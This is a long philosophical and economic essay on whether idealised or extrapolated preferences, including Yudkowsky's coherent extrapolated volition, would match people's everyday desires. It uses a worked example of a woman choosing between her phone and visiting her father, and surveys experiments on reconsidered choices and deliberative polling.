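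Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts them. They see no psychological evidence for such an agent. Some psychologists divide thinking into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one, but there is no obvious reason to expect the slow system to have consistent preferences of its own, since it evolved later and seems mainly to support the fast one.

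They also argue that removing every error might not make a person's choices consistent. In their example, Joe takes cake at a cafeteria if the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit if the fruit is at the front. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and access to all published information. He knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. Those facts may still not settle which option is better overall. In that case SuperReasoner can take whichever one is at the front, as Joe does, without making a mistake.

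Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. A household that pays more than it needs to for the same energy because the tariffs are confusing would presumably prefer a cheaper tariff. But the tariffs have an objective order, from cheap to expensive, which cake and fruit don't have.

Hausman denied that purification needs an inner agent. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, recounts Hausman's example of someone who cares about her health and regrets her sugar binges. Hausman argued that we can tell she would choose fruit if she were fully rational just by knowing her concerns, her regrets and the facts about sugar. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied in *‘On the Econ within’* that Joe, who chooses cake in a cafeteria and regrets it in front of a mirror, may care about his health and also value small pleasures and spontaneity. They asked why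 his regret should have more authority than his choice. They also acknowledged that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they were criticising.

Beck offers a more precise defence. For Beck, a person's purified preferences are those of a version of her whose beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, and who otherwise differs from her as little as possible. This version doesn't have to exist inside her. Beck recognises that there may be several equally close versions, and Ruth's case shows how much this matters. Suppose she intends to see her father every week, believes that she can only do so by going on Tuesday, and doesn't intend to go on Tuesday. She could become consistent with a single change, either by deciding to go, which keeps her ideal, or by giving up the weekly visits, which keeps her choice.

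In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*, DesRoches would break the tie by looking for a commitment Ruth already has. If she values her time with her father, feels strongly about it and would still endorse it on reflection, her true preference is to follow a plan based on that commitment. DesRoches thinks she would do best to stick to the plan without taking precautions, unlike a man who drinks a litre of water before entering the cafeteria to dull his cravings. Sticking to the plan would spare him the discomfort, but only if he could manage it, and Ruth usually can't. DesRoches accepts that this approach won't cover every choice. It also doesn't help when two commitments conflict, such as Ruth's to her father and to her own rest.

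The replies show that we can idealise a preference without believing in an inner rational agent, but not that the result will be unique. This is less of a problem for CEV than for purification, because Yudkowsky expected spread and muddle and acknowledged that the procedure might find no clear answer.

### Which changes to allow

Whether Ruth's idealised preference matches her near-mode desire depends on where we stop idealising it. Suppose she knows her father will be awake, gives half weight to anything that comes later, and hasn't thought of visiting him after work.

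| Changes allowed | What she wants for Tuesday | What has happened to her ends |
|---|---|---|
| More facts | To stay in with her phone, since a visit at seven still comes to −1 | Nothing |
| Also better planning | To call on her father on the way home, at +1 | Nothing |
| Also complete self-control | The same, now at −2 + 6 = +4, and she would even go out at seven, at +2 | Nothing, but she weighs the present differently |
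| Also the character she wishes she had | To see her father, and not to watch strangers humiliate one another when she gets home | She has lost one |
| Also fifty years of growing up with others | Perhaps to see her father, perhaps to sing in a choir | She may have lost several and gained others |

In the first row, Ruth's idealised preference is for exactly what she does now. In the second and third, she acts differently to serve ends she already has. In the last two only, she stops wanting something she now wants for its own sake. An economist who stops at self-control could therefore report that Ruth's idealised preferences match what she wants now, and a philosopher who goes on to character could report that they don't, even if the two agree on every fact about her.

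Someone also has to decide which changes to allow. Thaler and Sunstein choose the changes themselves, as Railton does. Yudkowsky would leave part of the decision to Ruth, but her answer could depend on whether the AI asks on Sunday, when she is thinking about the sort of person she would like to be, or at seven on Tuesday, when she has the phone in her hand.

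## Whether idealisation leads back to everyday desires

Suppose an AI changed Ruth in every way on Yudkowsky's list. She might start visiting her father every week, or she might stay on the sofa with her phone, no longer thinking she ought to be anywhere else. Robin Hanson offers several arguments for expecting her to stay on the sofa. He thinks that people's ideals would survive close inspection less well than their everyday desires.

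### What self-knowledge would remove

If Ruth holds her ideals mainly to make a good impression, she may lose interest in them once she knows this. In *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*, Hanson writes that people who discover they are hypocrites can either start living up to their ideals or admit that they care about them less than they thought. Most people try to live up to them, but Hanson thinks they mostly just deceive themselves more thoroughly. For example, someone might grant that many charities do little good, then cite an article that says hers is different.

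Hanson again compares the conscious mind to a company's publicists. He guesses that if they had to become more honest with as little sacrifice as possible, they would mostly admit to the company's low motives, because getting it to adopt high ones would take more sacrifice. On this view, a more honest Ruth would say that she likes her sofa and that her father manages well enough without her.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments. He accepted that the real causes of his actions might differ from what he believed, but he didn't think this changed which ideals he had chosen. He said he had made his decision and now needed to enforce it.

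Hanson's guess applies to people with ordinary willpower, who find it easier to admit a low motive than to change it. Arbital's version of CEV adds some self-control as well as self-knowledge, and self-control makes ideals easier to follow. The order of these changes could matter. If Ruth learned about her motives first, she might give up on the visits before she had the self-control to make them. If she gained the self-control first, she might visit every week for a year, grow attached to the visits and hardly care why she had started.

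Learning where an ideal came from doesn't by itself give her a reason to drop it, either. The toy agent in Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* wants pleasure but doesn't want anyone to wire-head it (stimulate its brain to produce constant pleasure), and it can't quite say why. Its unconscious part gave it this aversion because a wire-headed agent would have little chance of gaining sex, status or power. Many people share the aversion, and they could reasonably keep it whatever its origin.

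Self-knowledge might also shrink an ideal without removing it. Wei Dai has more recently described morality as largely a status game, which people have reason not to mention because talking about status tends to lower their own. Competition for status can push an ideal to extremes. In China, the duty to one's parents grew so demanding that some people cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a broth for a sick parent. A daughter who recognised the competition would surely stop short of cutting herself, but she might still want to care for her parents when they were ill.

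The same scrutiny can count against an everyday desire, as it did against Fred's wish to kill Steve. *Wanting to Want*, a blog post, describes Mimi, a heroin addict who wants not to want heroin, and Larry, a closeted gay man who is ashamed of his desire. If they understood themselves better, Mimi would presumably still want to lose her craving, while Larry might lose his shame and keep his desire.

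Many urges also serve a person's image. *Urges vs. Goals*, a post that Yudkowsky helped to revise, defines urges as concrete emotional pulls and goals as what we tell ourselves we are aiming at when we think in words. Its examples include the urge to drink a hot cocoa and the urge to avoid embarrassment by having something to add to a log of accomplishments. Ruth may check her phone partly to see who has admired her photographs. If she rejected every want that turned out to be about her image, she would lose some of her reasons for checking her phone as well as some of her novels.

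However, urges may be harder to get rid of than ideals. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, describe addicts who know that taking the drug again will lose them their family, friends and job, and who take it anyway. Some neither enjoy the drug nor expect to. Ruth's urge to use her phone is much weaker, but she too might drop an ideal after hearing a good argument against it and go on reaching for the phone whatever anyone told her. If an AI added only self-knowledge and then looked at what motivated her, it might find her ideals gone and her urges intact. Her idealised preference would then match her near-mode desire only because the desire doesn't respond to information, which is a poor reason to think the phone is good for her.

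A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's blog post *CEV* suggests identifying such desires by their own features and removing them directly. We could ask whether an earlier version of the person would have wanted the desire gone, and whether an almost identical version without it would be glad to have lost it. The answer to both is yes for heroin, though the commenter admits that there is no sharp line between heroin and, say, sex. Being glad afterwards can't be enough on its own, because Ruth might be glad of the free evenings if she stopped loving her father.

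### Thinking in concrete terms

Extrapolation might also favour everyday desires by making people think concretely. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a reply apparently written by Yudkowsky describes one of the first operations an AI would carry out. The AI would model a person who expects each course of action to have the results the AI expects. It would not tell a Christian fundamentalist that God doesn't exist and then model the fundamentalist screaming that it was wrong. According to the reply, these counterfactuals would "mostly eliminate far mode", except where it would apply to particular situations someone might live through.

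When a reader asked whether this had always been the plan, the writer said he hadn't formulated the issue explicitly at the time and was still unsure how to balance verbal decisions and urges. Suppose an AI gives Ruth an accurate and detailed expectation of Tuesday evening. She may choose the visit if the AI asks her to decide in words, but the AI may still predict that she would stay on the sofa at seven.

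Danziger's experiment on career advice weakly supports the argument from concreteness, because advisers who had been thinking concretely gave advice close to what other students chose for themselves.

Thinking about something in detail still differs from having it in front of you. An extrapolated Ruth would picture her father opening the door as clearly as the cold car and the traffic. She would also know how she would feel at ten o'clock after three hours on her phone. Brandt expected vivid thoughts of this kind to weaken some desires. So picturing the visit in detail would correct her mistakes about it, but it would give her no reason to count everything that comes later at half its value.

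Hanson offers a separate reason to trust near mode. He starts *Beware Far Values* from the claim that people give basic values more weight, relative to practical constraints, in far mode than in near mode. He can't see that people neglect their values much in very near choices, such as what to have for lunch or whether to hit the snooze button again. If people get the balance about right there, and if values don't matter more in distant matters, then people must overrate values in far mode.

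Hanson thinks this bias does the most harm when people share a value. If some voters care most about freedom and others about reducing crime, their errors partly cancel out. Nearly everyone values medicine, education and military defence, and Hanson believes we get far too much of all three as a result.

The weak step is the claim that near choices are about right. Hanson's own list includes looking at Facebook yet again, and many people say they get this sort of choice wrong. One commenter on the post says we would have fewer addicts if near choices struck a good balance.

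Values may also deserve more weight in some distant choices, because constraints can change before they are carried out. Someone choosing a career, for example, has years to gain a qualification. But Hanson is surely right that distant plans involve at least as many practical details as near ones, and that people who ignore those details become too confident. Someone who doesn't know what a plan will require should allow for a typical amount of trouble rather than none.

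Both kinds of error could affect Ruth at once. Suppose she is planning up to four visits to her father over two weeks, each worth less than the one before because he tires of company. Each visit takes 4 units of effort, but on Sunday she forgets the cold and the traffic and expects only 2. On the evening of a visit she knows the true effort, but present bias makes her halve the benefit.

| Visit | Benefit | As she sees it on Sunday | As she sees it on the evening | With both errors corrected |
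|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 9 − 2 = +7 | 4.5 − 4 = +0.5 | 9 − 4 = +5 |
| Second | 6 | 6 − 2 = +4 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 6 − 4 = +2 |
| Third | 3.5 | 3.5 − 2 = +1.5 | 1.75 − 4 = −2.25 | 3.5 − 4 = −0.5 |
| Fourth | 2.5 | 2.5 − 2 = +0.5 | 1.25 − 4 = −2.75 | 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 |

(Present bias also halves both figures on Sunday, but this doesn't change which visits seem worthwhile.)

Ruth plans four visits, makes one, and would make two if she corrected both errors. Greater self-control would get her to the second visit, but it wouldn't give her a reason to make the third or fourth, which she planned only because she underestimated the effort. With other numbers, the corrected answer could be closer to her plan or to her choice. Someone who regards the extra weight she puts on the present as part of what she wants, rather than as an error, would say that one visit was right.

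Her ends are the same in every column of the table, so neither concreteness nor self-control has changed what she ultimately wants. An argument for a deeper failure to converge therefore needs other grounds.

### Why people recoil from utopia

Hanson's example of utopia does involve ends. People say they want a society with peace, prosperity and justice, and would make sacrifices to create it. Yet Hanson observes in *What Hypocrisy Feels Like* that the idea stirs little emotion in them. As soon as someone describes such a society vividly, he says, they usually find fault with it, even if it has every feature they asked for. Similarly, even people who are sure of going to heaven don't want to die.

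Hanson's explanation is that people want to rise above others, and a society without conflict gives them few chances to do so. They endorse the ideal in far mode because doing so makes them look good. As the description becomes more concrete, they object because of their real motives but invent a public-spirited reason. If this is right, an extrapolated person who imagined the ideal society in detail and understood her own motives might reject it and ask for a contest she could win.

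Hanson cites a study of 87,000 people in Britain as evidence that people mainly care about rank. Their income rank strongly predicted their life satisfaction. Once the researchers controlled for rank and factors such as age, education and marriage, neither a person's own income nor the average income of comparable people predicted satisfaction. Two later papers found the same for psychological distress and nine measures of health.

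A reader of Hanson's post distrusts studies that control for so much of life. The reader also calculates that moving up by a tenth of the ranking, say from 40th to 20th out of 200, raises satisfaction by only about 1.8%, so almost all of a person's happiness must depend on other things. Someone else defends the study as a fair test, since absolute income could have been the better predictor. But the study tests only whether absolute income or income rank better predicts satisfaction. People of high rank may be happier because others treat them with more respect, rather than because they enjoy having others below them, and the researchers didn't ask anyone about ideal societies.

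Another reader explains the recoil more simply, arguing that utopias seem attractive only while the description is vague, because the details reveal drawbacks that people would rightly reject. For example, perfect safety sounds less appealing once it includes a camera in every kitchen.

Differences in taste could have a similar effect, even without a hidden price. Suppose a writer adds ten details to an appealing outline, that nine readers in ten like each detail, and that liking one makes a reader no more likely to like another. The share who like all ten is

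0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so about two-thirds of readers will find something to complain about, and none of them has to be a hypocrite.

Researchers could test Hanson's explanation against the one about what a society demands of people. They would describe several societies in equal detail, varying how much chance people have to rise above others and how much each society demands of them.

| Society described | If people recoil because they can't rise | If people recoil because of the costs |
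|---|---|---|
| Little rivalry, low costs | They recoil | They accept it |
| Little rivalry, high costs | They recoil | They recoil |
| Much rivalry, low costs | They accept it | They accept it |
| Much rivalry, high costs | They accept it | They recoil |

Most real descriptions of utopia resemble the society with little rivalry and high costs, so people's reactions to them don't settle the matter. Reactions to a society with little rivalry and low costs would be much more informative. Researchers would have to make sure participants believed the costs were low, and that the society was not simply duller than the others.

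One reader suggests a test that needs no new descriptions. If Hanson is right, people who expect to lose the contest for status should like concrete utopias more than people who expect to win. That would be weaker evidence, because people at the bottom also stand to gain more from comfort and security. Both explanations could therefore predict this result.

If a person recoils from her ideal because of its practical drawbacks, her idealised self would keep the ideal and look for a better design, changing only the means. If she recoils because she wants status, a better design won't help, and her idealised self would have to give up either the ideal or the wish to rise in status. Hanson expects her to give up the ideal, but knowing that she wants both doesn't tell her which to keep.

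### Desires that depend on circumstances

The wish to rise above others may depend on conditions that idealisation would change. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to succeed at hunting and become chief, with a modern computer scientist. The scientist wants to know whether a large random pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, could end with every cell off. With plenty of food and a long education, the hunter-gatherer might come to care about such questions and forget about hunting.

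The desire to be chief could last longer. If he wants to be chief because chiefs eat well and have protection, he may lose interest once everyone has both. If he has come to value rank for its own sake, as Harsanyi thinks people can, the desire may survive as a wish to be the first to solve the problem about the grid. More wealth can't satisfy that wish for everybody. In any ranking of 200 people, however rich, the average position is 100.5 and only one person can come first. People could set up many rankings, so that one person came first in chess and another in singing, but somebody would still come last in each.

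People who grew up longer together might become less competitive or more so. Yudkowsky hoped for kinder influences and would let the AI leave out some bad ones, but then the result would depend largely on the decision about which influences to leave out. We can't conclude that rivalry would disappear just because someone has designed an extrapolation in which it does.

CEV also differs from an ideal adviser here. Suppose an extrapolated Ruth has unlimited time, doesn't need money and no longer cares about promotion. The actual Ruth has rent to pay. An adviser who asks what she would want in the actual Ruth's position has to take the rent into account, and may tell her to compete for the job. An idealised person can therefore lack everyday desires that depend on scarcity but still advise her actual self to act on them.

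### When the idealised self is a stranger

Suppose that fifty years of extrapolation turn Ruth into someone who loves choral singing most of all, while the actual Ruth finds it dull and slightly embarrassing. Many philosophers would hesitate to say that she really wants a choir. Railton held that anything good in itself for a person must connect with what he would find to some degree compelling or attractive, at least if he were rational and aware. He said that to deny this would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* sets out to interpret this passage.

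Philosophers often turn this thought into a resonance constraint, on which something is good for a person only if she values it in the right way. Fanciullo's example is Ann, whose job is tedious and meaningless, whose family manipulates her and whose religion only shames her. It would be absurd to insist that these are good for her because work, family and religion are good for most people.

Fanciullo nevertheless thinks the constraint demands too much. Someone might spend her whole life happily eating, dancing and reading, but not value enjoyment. A strict version of the constraint implies that this enjoyment does her no good, and that her life goes no better than one spent staring at a wall without emotion. Babies, cats and dogs probably can't value anything, yet health is good for a baby. Fanciullo therefore proposes a weaker requirement, that a thing can be good for a person only if she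 has some positive feeling in connection with it. Ann has no such feeling in connection with her job, her family or her religion, so they fail even this weaker requirement.

Sarch (2010) rejects even the general idea that something can be good for a person in itself only if she is capable of caring about it. He examines five arguments for this idea by the philosopher Connie Rosati and concludes that none succeeds.

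The weaker requirement would still rule out some idealised preferences, but it wouldn't lead Ruth back to her phone. She has warm feelings about her father as well as about a quiet evening, so visiting him and staying on the sofa both meet the requirement. Even the choir might meet it if she enjoyed the company. Much also depends on what Railton's condition "rational and aware" includes. If it covers only knowing the facts, the choir has to appeal to someone fairly similar to Ruth as she is now, but if it covers fifty years of education, almost anything might appeal to her by the end.

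Rosati worried about the opposite danger, that the idealised person might have too little to do with the actual one. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, describes her target as the view that a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, in imagination as well as intellect, her situation and the various ways her life might go. Ruth would have to understand what it is like to live as a nun, a soldier or a professional gambler. To appreciate each of those lives from the inside, she might need traits that don't fit together in one person. If she somehow acquired them all, the actual Ruth could reasonably ask why the resulting person's opinion should settle what is good for her.

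Sobel adds that there are some lives nobody can know from the inside while also knowing the alternatives. Part of what it is like to grow up in an isolated religious community, for example, is not knowing any other way to live. The philosopher David Velleman also pointed out in 1988 that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how someone presents them. A film of her father eating alone might prompt Ruth to drive to see him, while an accurate table of how he spends his evenings might not. Full information therefore doesn't determine what she would want unless it specifies how the facts are presented.

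Rosati later wrote that we have "pretty conclusive reasons" to reject any theory that bases a person's welfare on her desires. Not everyone agrees. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, considers Rosati's complaint that the full-information view identifies a person with her current motives, and so can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be. A person's ideals may conflict with those motives, but Beaulieu answers that we can count her ideals among her motives. An adviser would then have to speak for Ruth's wish to be a more attentive daughter as well as her wish to rest. That makes the adviser less of a stranger but brings back the problem of how much weight to give each wish.

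For some people, even removing their false beliefs might leave little of who they were. A commenter on Wei Dai's post gives the example of the man behind Time Cube, a website claiming that each day is really four days at once. The commenter thinks "not much" would be left of him without his delusions, because he had built his identity and values on them. Few people are in his position, but a person whose work, friendships and hopes all rest on her religion could lose nearly as much if the religion turned out to be false.

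So if we change Ruth too little, her idealised preference only repeats her desire for the phone, and if we change her too much, it belongs to somebody else. There is some room in between. An adviser could explain the two-visit plan to her in a minute by reminding her of the traffic and of how she usually feels at ten o'clock, and she would probably recognise it as what she wanted.

Finding a rule for where to stop is harder. In *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death*, readers discuss a person who changes by stages until the original might no longer recognise the result. One reader considers letting the final version talk to the original only in writing, using if-then statements with probabilities attached, so that it would have to inform rather than manipulate. The reader is not sure this would prevent brainwashing, and doubts that many people who started out racist would come to see racism as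 wrong this way. The reader says we might just have to accept that a racist's extrapolated volition would still be racist. A test strict enough to save Ruth from the choir could also leave other people's worst desires unchanged.

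## Whether reflection changes people's minds and brings them together

Researchers can't give Ruth fifty more years of growing up and then ask her what she wants, but they can show people two of their own choices that conflict and ask whether they would like to change either. This idealises people only very slightly, because it gives them some extra thought and a new fact about themselves but doesn't change their characters. Most of these experiments use gambles, because decision theorists have exact rules for when two choices between gambles conflict. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments since 2010 that ask whether people break such rules by mistake or on purpose.

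### Arguing with people about their choices

In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to choose between some imaginary gambles, and Savage's answers broke a rule of his own theory of rational choice. Savage thought it over, changed his answers and concluded that he had corrected an error.

A simple version of the problem uses a hundred numbered tickets, one of which will win.

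| Option | Tickets 1–20 | Tickets 21–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | £10 | £10 | £10 |
| First choice, risky | £15 | Nothing | £10 |
| Second choice, safe | £10 | £10 | Nothing |
| Second choice, risky | £15 | Nothing | Nothing |

Someone may well take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle. Under the principle, you should ignore tickets 26 to 100, because within each choice they pay the same whichever option you take. Without them, the two choices are identical. Allais thought the pattern was reasonable. If you can have £10 for certain, you may not want to risk it, but if you will probably win nothing anyway, you may as well try for the bigger prize.

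Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, gave people an argument against whatever they had chosen and let them choose again. Violating Savage's axiom remained the most common pattern, though there were only 29 participants and the money was imaginary. In a second experiment, which Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) describe in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, people read arguments for both sides before they chose. Participants found the argument against the axiom more convincing, yet most of them followed the axiom on Allais's problem.

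Later researchers repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real money. At first, 60 people broke the rule and 87 followed it. After reading the opposing argument, 32 of the 60 switched to following the rule and 33 of the 87 switched to breaking it. So 44% of people changed sides, but the number who broke the rule rose only from 60 to 61.

The arguments did have one lasting effect on the group. At the start, the people who broke the rule were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse, which nobody defends. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 followed Allais's pattern. Reflection seems to have removed many careless errors and left a real disagreement.

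This is a problem for any procedure that idealises people by having them consider more arguments, because two people who began on opposite sides could each hear a good argument, change their minds and still disagree.

### Rules people accept and break

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, six rules of rational choice without arguing for them. They used coloured circles to stand for gambles. For each rule, people could let it choose for them or choose for themselves, and about 85% let the rule choose. The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, to check that people weren't simply agreeing to everything, and only 11% accepted the opposites.

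People then made 33 choices between gambles for real money. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference small enough to be chance. A rule that someone wants to follow is a stated ideal, and here it didn't help predict what people would do.

Finally, the researchers showed people each rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it. People could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

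| Accepted rule | Times broken | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way if the same choice comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Don't switch because a part that both gambles share has changed | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
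| Don't switch because the same third gamble has been mixed into both | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the gamble with the better chance of beating any given sum | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The opposites of the rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed both or made changes that still broke the rule.)

When people resolved a conflict between a rule and their own choices by changing only one of the two, they kept the rule and changed their choices about four times in five. With the opposite rules, they did this only about one time in three, so they weren't just obeying whatever rule was on the screen.

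The last of the six rules was the most popular, with 90% accepting it, but people who broke it left the conflict alone half the time. They probably did not see that they had chosen the worse gamble, or were tired, rather than having thought it over and decided they preferred it. In another version of the experiment, where people had to pay a dollar to keep a choice for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. A choice may therefore survive reconsideration only because the person didn't understand the problem or had stopped paying attention.

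In an online follow-up with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that more reflective people were less likely to side with the rule about mixing in a third gamble. They measured reflection with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Among people who scored below average on the puzzles, 36% changed their choices to fit the rule and 17% dropped it. Among people who scored above average, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the rule. An AI that extrapolated what people would want if they thought better could not assume that they would keep their principles.

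Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data so that people who broke many rules didn't count for more than others. They found clear evidence that people corrected their choices more often after breaking a rule than after breaking its opposite in only two of the six cases, the two rules about options A, B and C. For the rule about choosing the same way twice, the lack of clear evidence may only reflect a shortage of data, since people had broken its opposite just seven times.

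Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about picking A from a smaller set on 451 Americans online. People who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The 21% was well below the 71% found in the laboratory on the same measure.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people don't recognise violations of the more complicated rules, but that those who break the rule about mixing in a third gamble, which is closely related to Savage's, may reject it. The difference matters for idealisation because a better-informed person would correct a violation she had failed to notice but keep one she had considered and approved of.

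### Reconsidering a risky investment

Benjamin and colleagues designed their experiment with idealised preferences in mind, citing Railton. They assume that people's reconsidered choices are closer than their initial ones to what they would want after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning. They admit this may be false, because getting closer to ideal conditions does not necessarily bring a person closer to the answer they would give under those conditions.

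Researchers asked 596 students at Cornell University to imagine investing for retirement, and described the same investments in several ways. When a student's answers conflicted, the researchers showed the student both answers and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. They also showed students pairs of answers that already agreed. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and repeated the whole exercise.

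These 237 students revised their answers 46% of the time when the answers conflicted and 2% of the time when the answers were consistent. Over the two sessions, the share of possible conflicts that occurred fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. Circular preferences, like the one about pizza toppings, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

One kind of conflict didn't become rarer. Some students chose differently between the same options depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment. This happened in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. These students may care about what they gave up, and if so, their idealised preferences would show the same conflict.

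The revisions moved slightly towards riskier investments. Benjamin and colleagues then fitted a model that separates each student's attitude to risk from random error. They found no clear change in the average attitude, while the variance of the errors fell by about 70%. On this account, most students had been fairly willing to take risks all along and had sometimes chosen safer investments by mistake. But the model assumes that each student has a steady underlying attitude to risk, and Infante and colleagues would object to that assumption.

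The students' explanations were more mixed. They explained 46% of revisions by saying they had made a mistake at first, and 38% by saying that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as accepting the rule. But students who gave the second answer weren't reporting an error, and if they were right, the procedure partly created the preferences it was supposed to uncover.

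The second session, held a few weeks after the first, also gives a rough measure of spread, the unpredictability that Yudkowsky expected in extrapolation. Among students who faced the same sums of money both times, 72.5% of first answers matched between the sessions, as did 77.7% of reconsidered answers. Reflection made the students a little more predictable, but more than a fifth of their reconsidered answers still differed between sessions.

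Some students may also have been trying to please the researchers. They read on the screen that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in a second question, and Benjamin and colleagues now think "and" would have been better.

None of these students faced a choice like Ruth's about whether to get up from a sofa. The closest evidence to her case comes from earlier work that Benjamin and colleagues review. People tend to discount a delayed $10 more steeply than a delayed $1,000, and Frederick and Read found that asking about both sums together did not reduce the difference. In other experiments, people chose between medical programmes that researchers described in terms of lives saved, lives lost or both. When people saw both descriptions, the share who chose the risky option fell between the shares for each description alone. If near and far mode work in the same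 way, considering her Sunday and Tuesday views together might lead Ruth to settle somewhere between them. That would not show that either view had been the mistake.

### Agreeing about lunch and disagreeing about the universe

All of these experiments measure whether people come to agree with themselves. CEV also needs them to agree with each other.

Stuart Armstrong argues in *CEV* that extrapolation would make agreement harder. He imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, an extreme libertarian and a utilitarian who wants to maximise total happiness. Their beliefs are a very poor guide to how they treat the people around them, since any of them could be rude or kind, but a better guide to how they vote and which charities they support. Their beliefs would matter most if each could redesign the universe. Armstrong thinks that one person's paradise would nearly always be hell for the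 others, and quite possibly for its designer too.

In Armstrong's terms, human minds are much more alike in near mode than in far mode. The wish to be better people draws on far-mode ideals, so the more an AI extrapolates, the less people will agree. Yudkowsky hoped that growing up together would bring people closer, but Armstrong thinks this clause only hides the problem. He would rather first find what humanity agrees on, then extrapolate from that.

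An invented example shows what the order changes. Three people score a policy by adding its effect on their daily lives to its fit with their vision of the world, multiplied by a number k. The further the AI extrapolates, the larger k becomes:

score = near part + (k × far part)

All three give the policy 2 for its effect on daily life. Their far parts are 6, −6 and 0.

| k | Anna | Boris | Chloe | Average | Do all three approve? |
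|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| ¼ | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| ½ | 5 | −1 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 1 | 8 | −4 | 2 | 2 | No |

Boris turns against the policy once k passes one third. An AI that looks for agreement before it extrapolates finds that everyone approves, while one that extrapolates fully first finds that Boris objects. The order matters here only because the rule demands agreement. The average is 2 for every k, because the far parts cancel out, so an AI that went by the average would adopt the policy in either order.

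Finding agreement first disadvantages Boris, because the AI would adopt the policy based on his views before reflection, even though a fully extrapolated Boris would score it at −4. Armstrong also doesn't explain how to extrapolate a volition that belongs to a group rather than to any individual.

Some of the replies to Armstrong question whether people are so alike in near mode. One commenter says that people converge easily because social reality is their main constraint. Another answers that this pressure makes people behave alike but brings their values together slowly, if at all. If the Marxist and the libertarian are both polite at work because rudeness would get them sacked, an AI that started from their manners would be starting from their employer's rules rather than from values they share.

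Even if people's desires really are similar, they can still conflict. Two brothers who both want the last slice of cake quarrel because they want the same thing. Many near-mode desires are like this, including the wish to rise above others, which Hanson thinks is very common. Armstrong's argument depends on people's everyday desires being compatible, but he shows at most that they are similar.

Another reply is that extrapolated people might compromise instead of trying to defeat each other. The commenter thinks cooperation has increased through history, so agreement should be easier after extrapolation. In the example, suppose Anna could concede to Boris something worth 5 to each of them. The scores at full extrapolation would then be 3, 1 and 2, and all three people would approve. Such a bargain is possible whenever the total is positive, as long as people can trade what they care about.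 A believer who thinks the libertarian's paradise is damned may be unwilling to trade. A further objection is that CEV is an algorithm rather than a continuation of historical trends, so its designers can't simply count on cooperation increasing.

One commenter would have the AI extrapolate each community's preferences separately instead of looking for agreement among all of humanity. Another objects that this would fix the division into communities permanently, even if people later learned something that made them "flee in horror" from it.

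Yudkowsky apparently replied that extrapolation would mostly eliminate far mode. If that is right, Armstrong's argument is weaker. But the Marxist could picture his ideal society accurately and still think it just, so some of the disagreement would probably remain.

### A weekend of growing up together

Political scientists have used deliberative polls to test a very short version of growing up together. They survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, gather them to talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

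The best-known American example is America in One Room, which brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend in 2019 to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, foreign policy and the environment. Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and colleagues (2021) also surveyed a comparison group that did not attend, and they report the results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*

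Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from about 80% to about 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from about 60% to about 20%. Members of each party also felt more than 10 points warmer towards the other on a 100-point scale.

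Parties can move closer together even as disagreement within them grows. When 80% of Republicans supported the immigration proposal, the chance that two Republicans picked at random would disagree about it was 32% (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). At 40% support, it was 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). Among Democrats, the chance of disagreement about the bonds fell from 48% to 32%. CEV depends on agreement between individuals, so a smaller gap between party averages is only partial evidence that deliberation would help.

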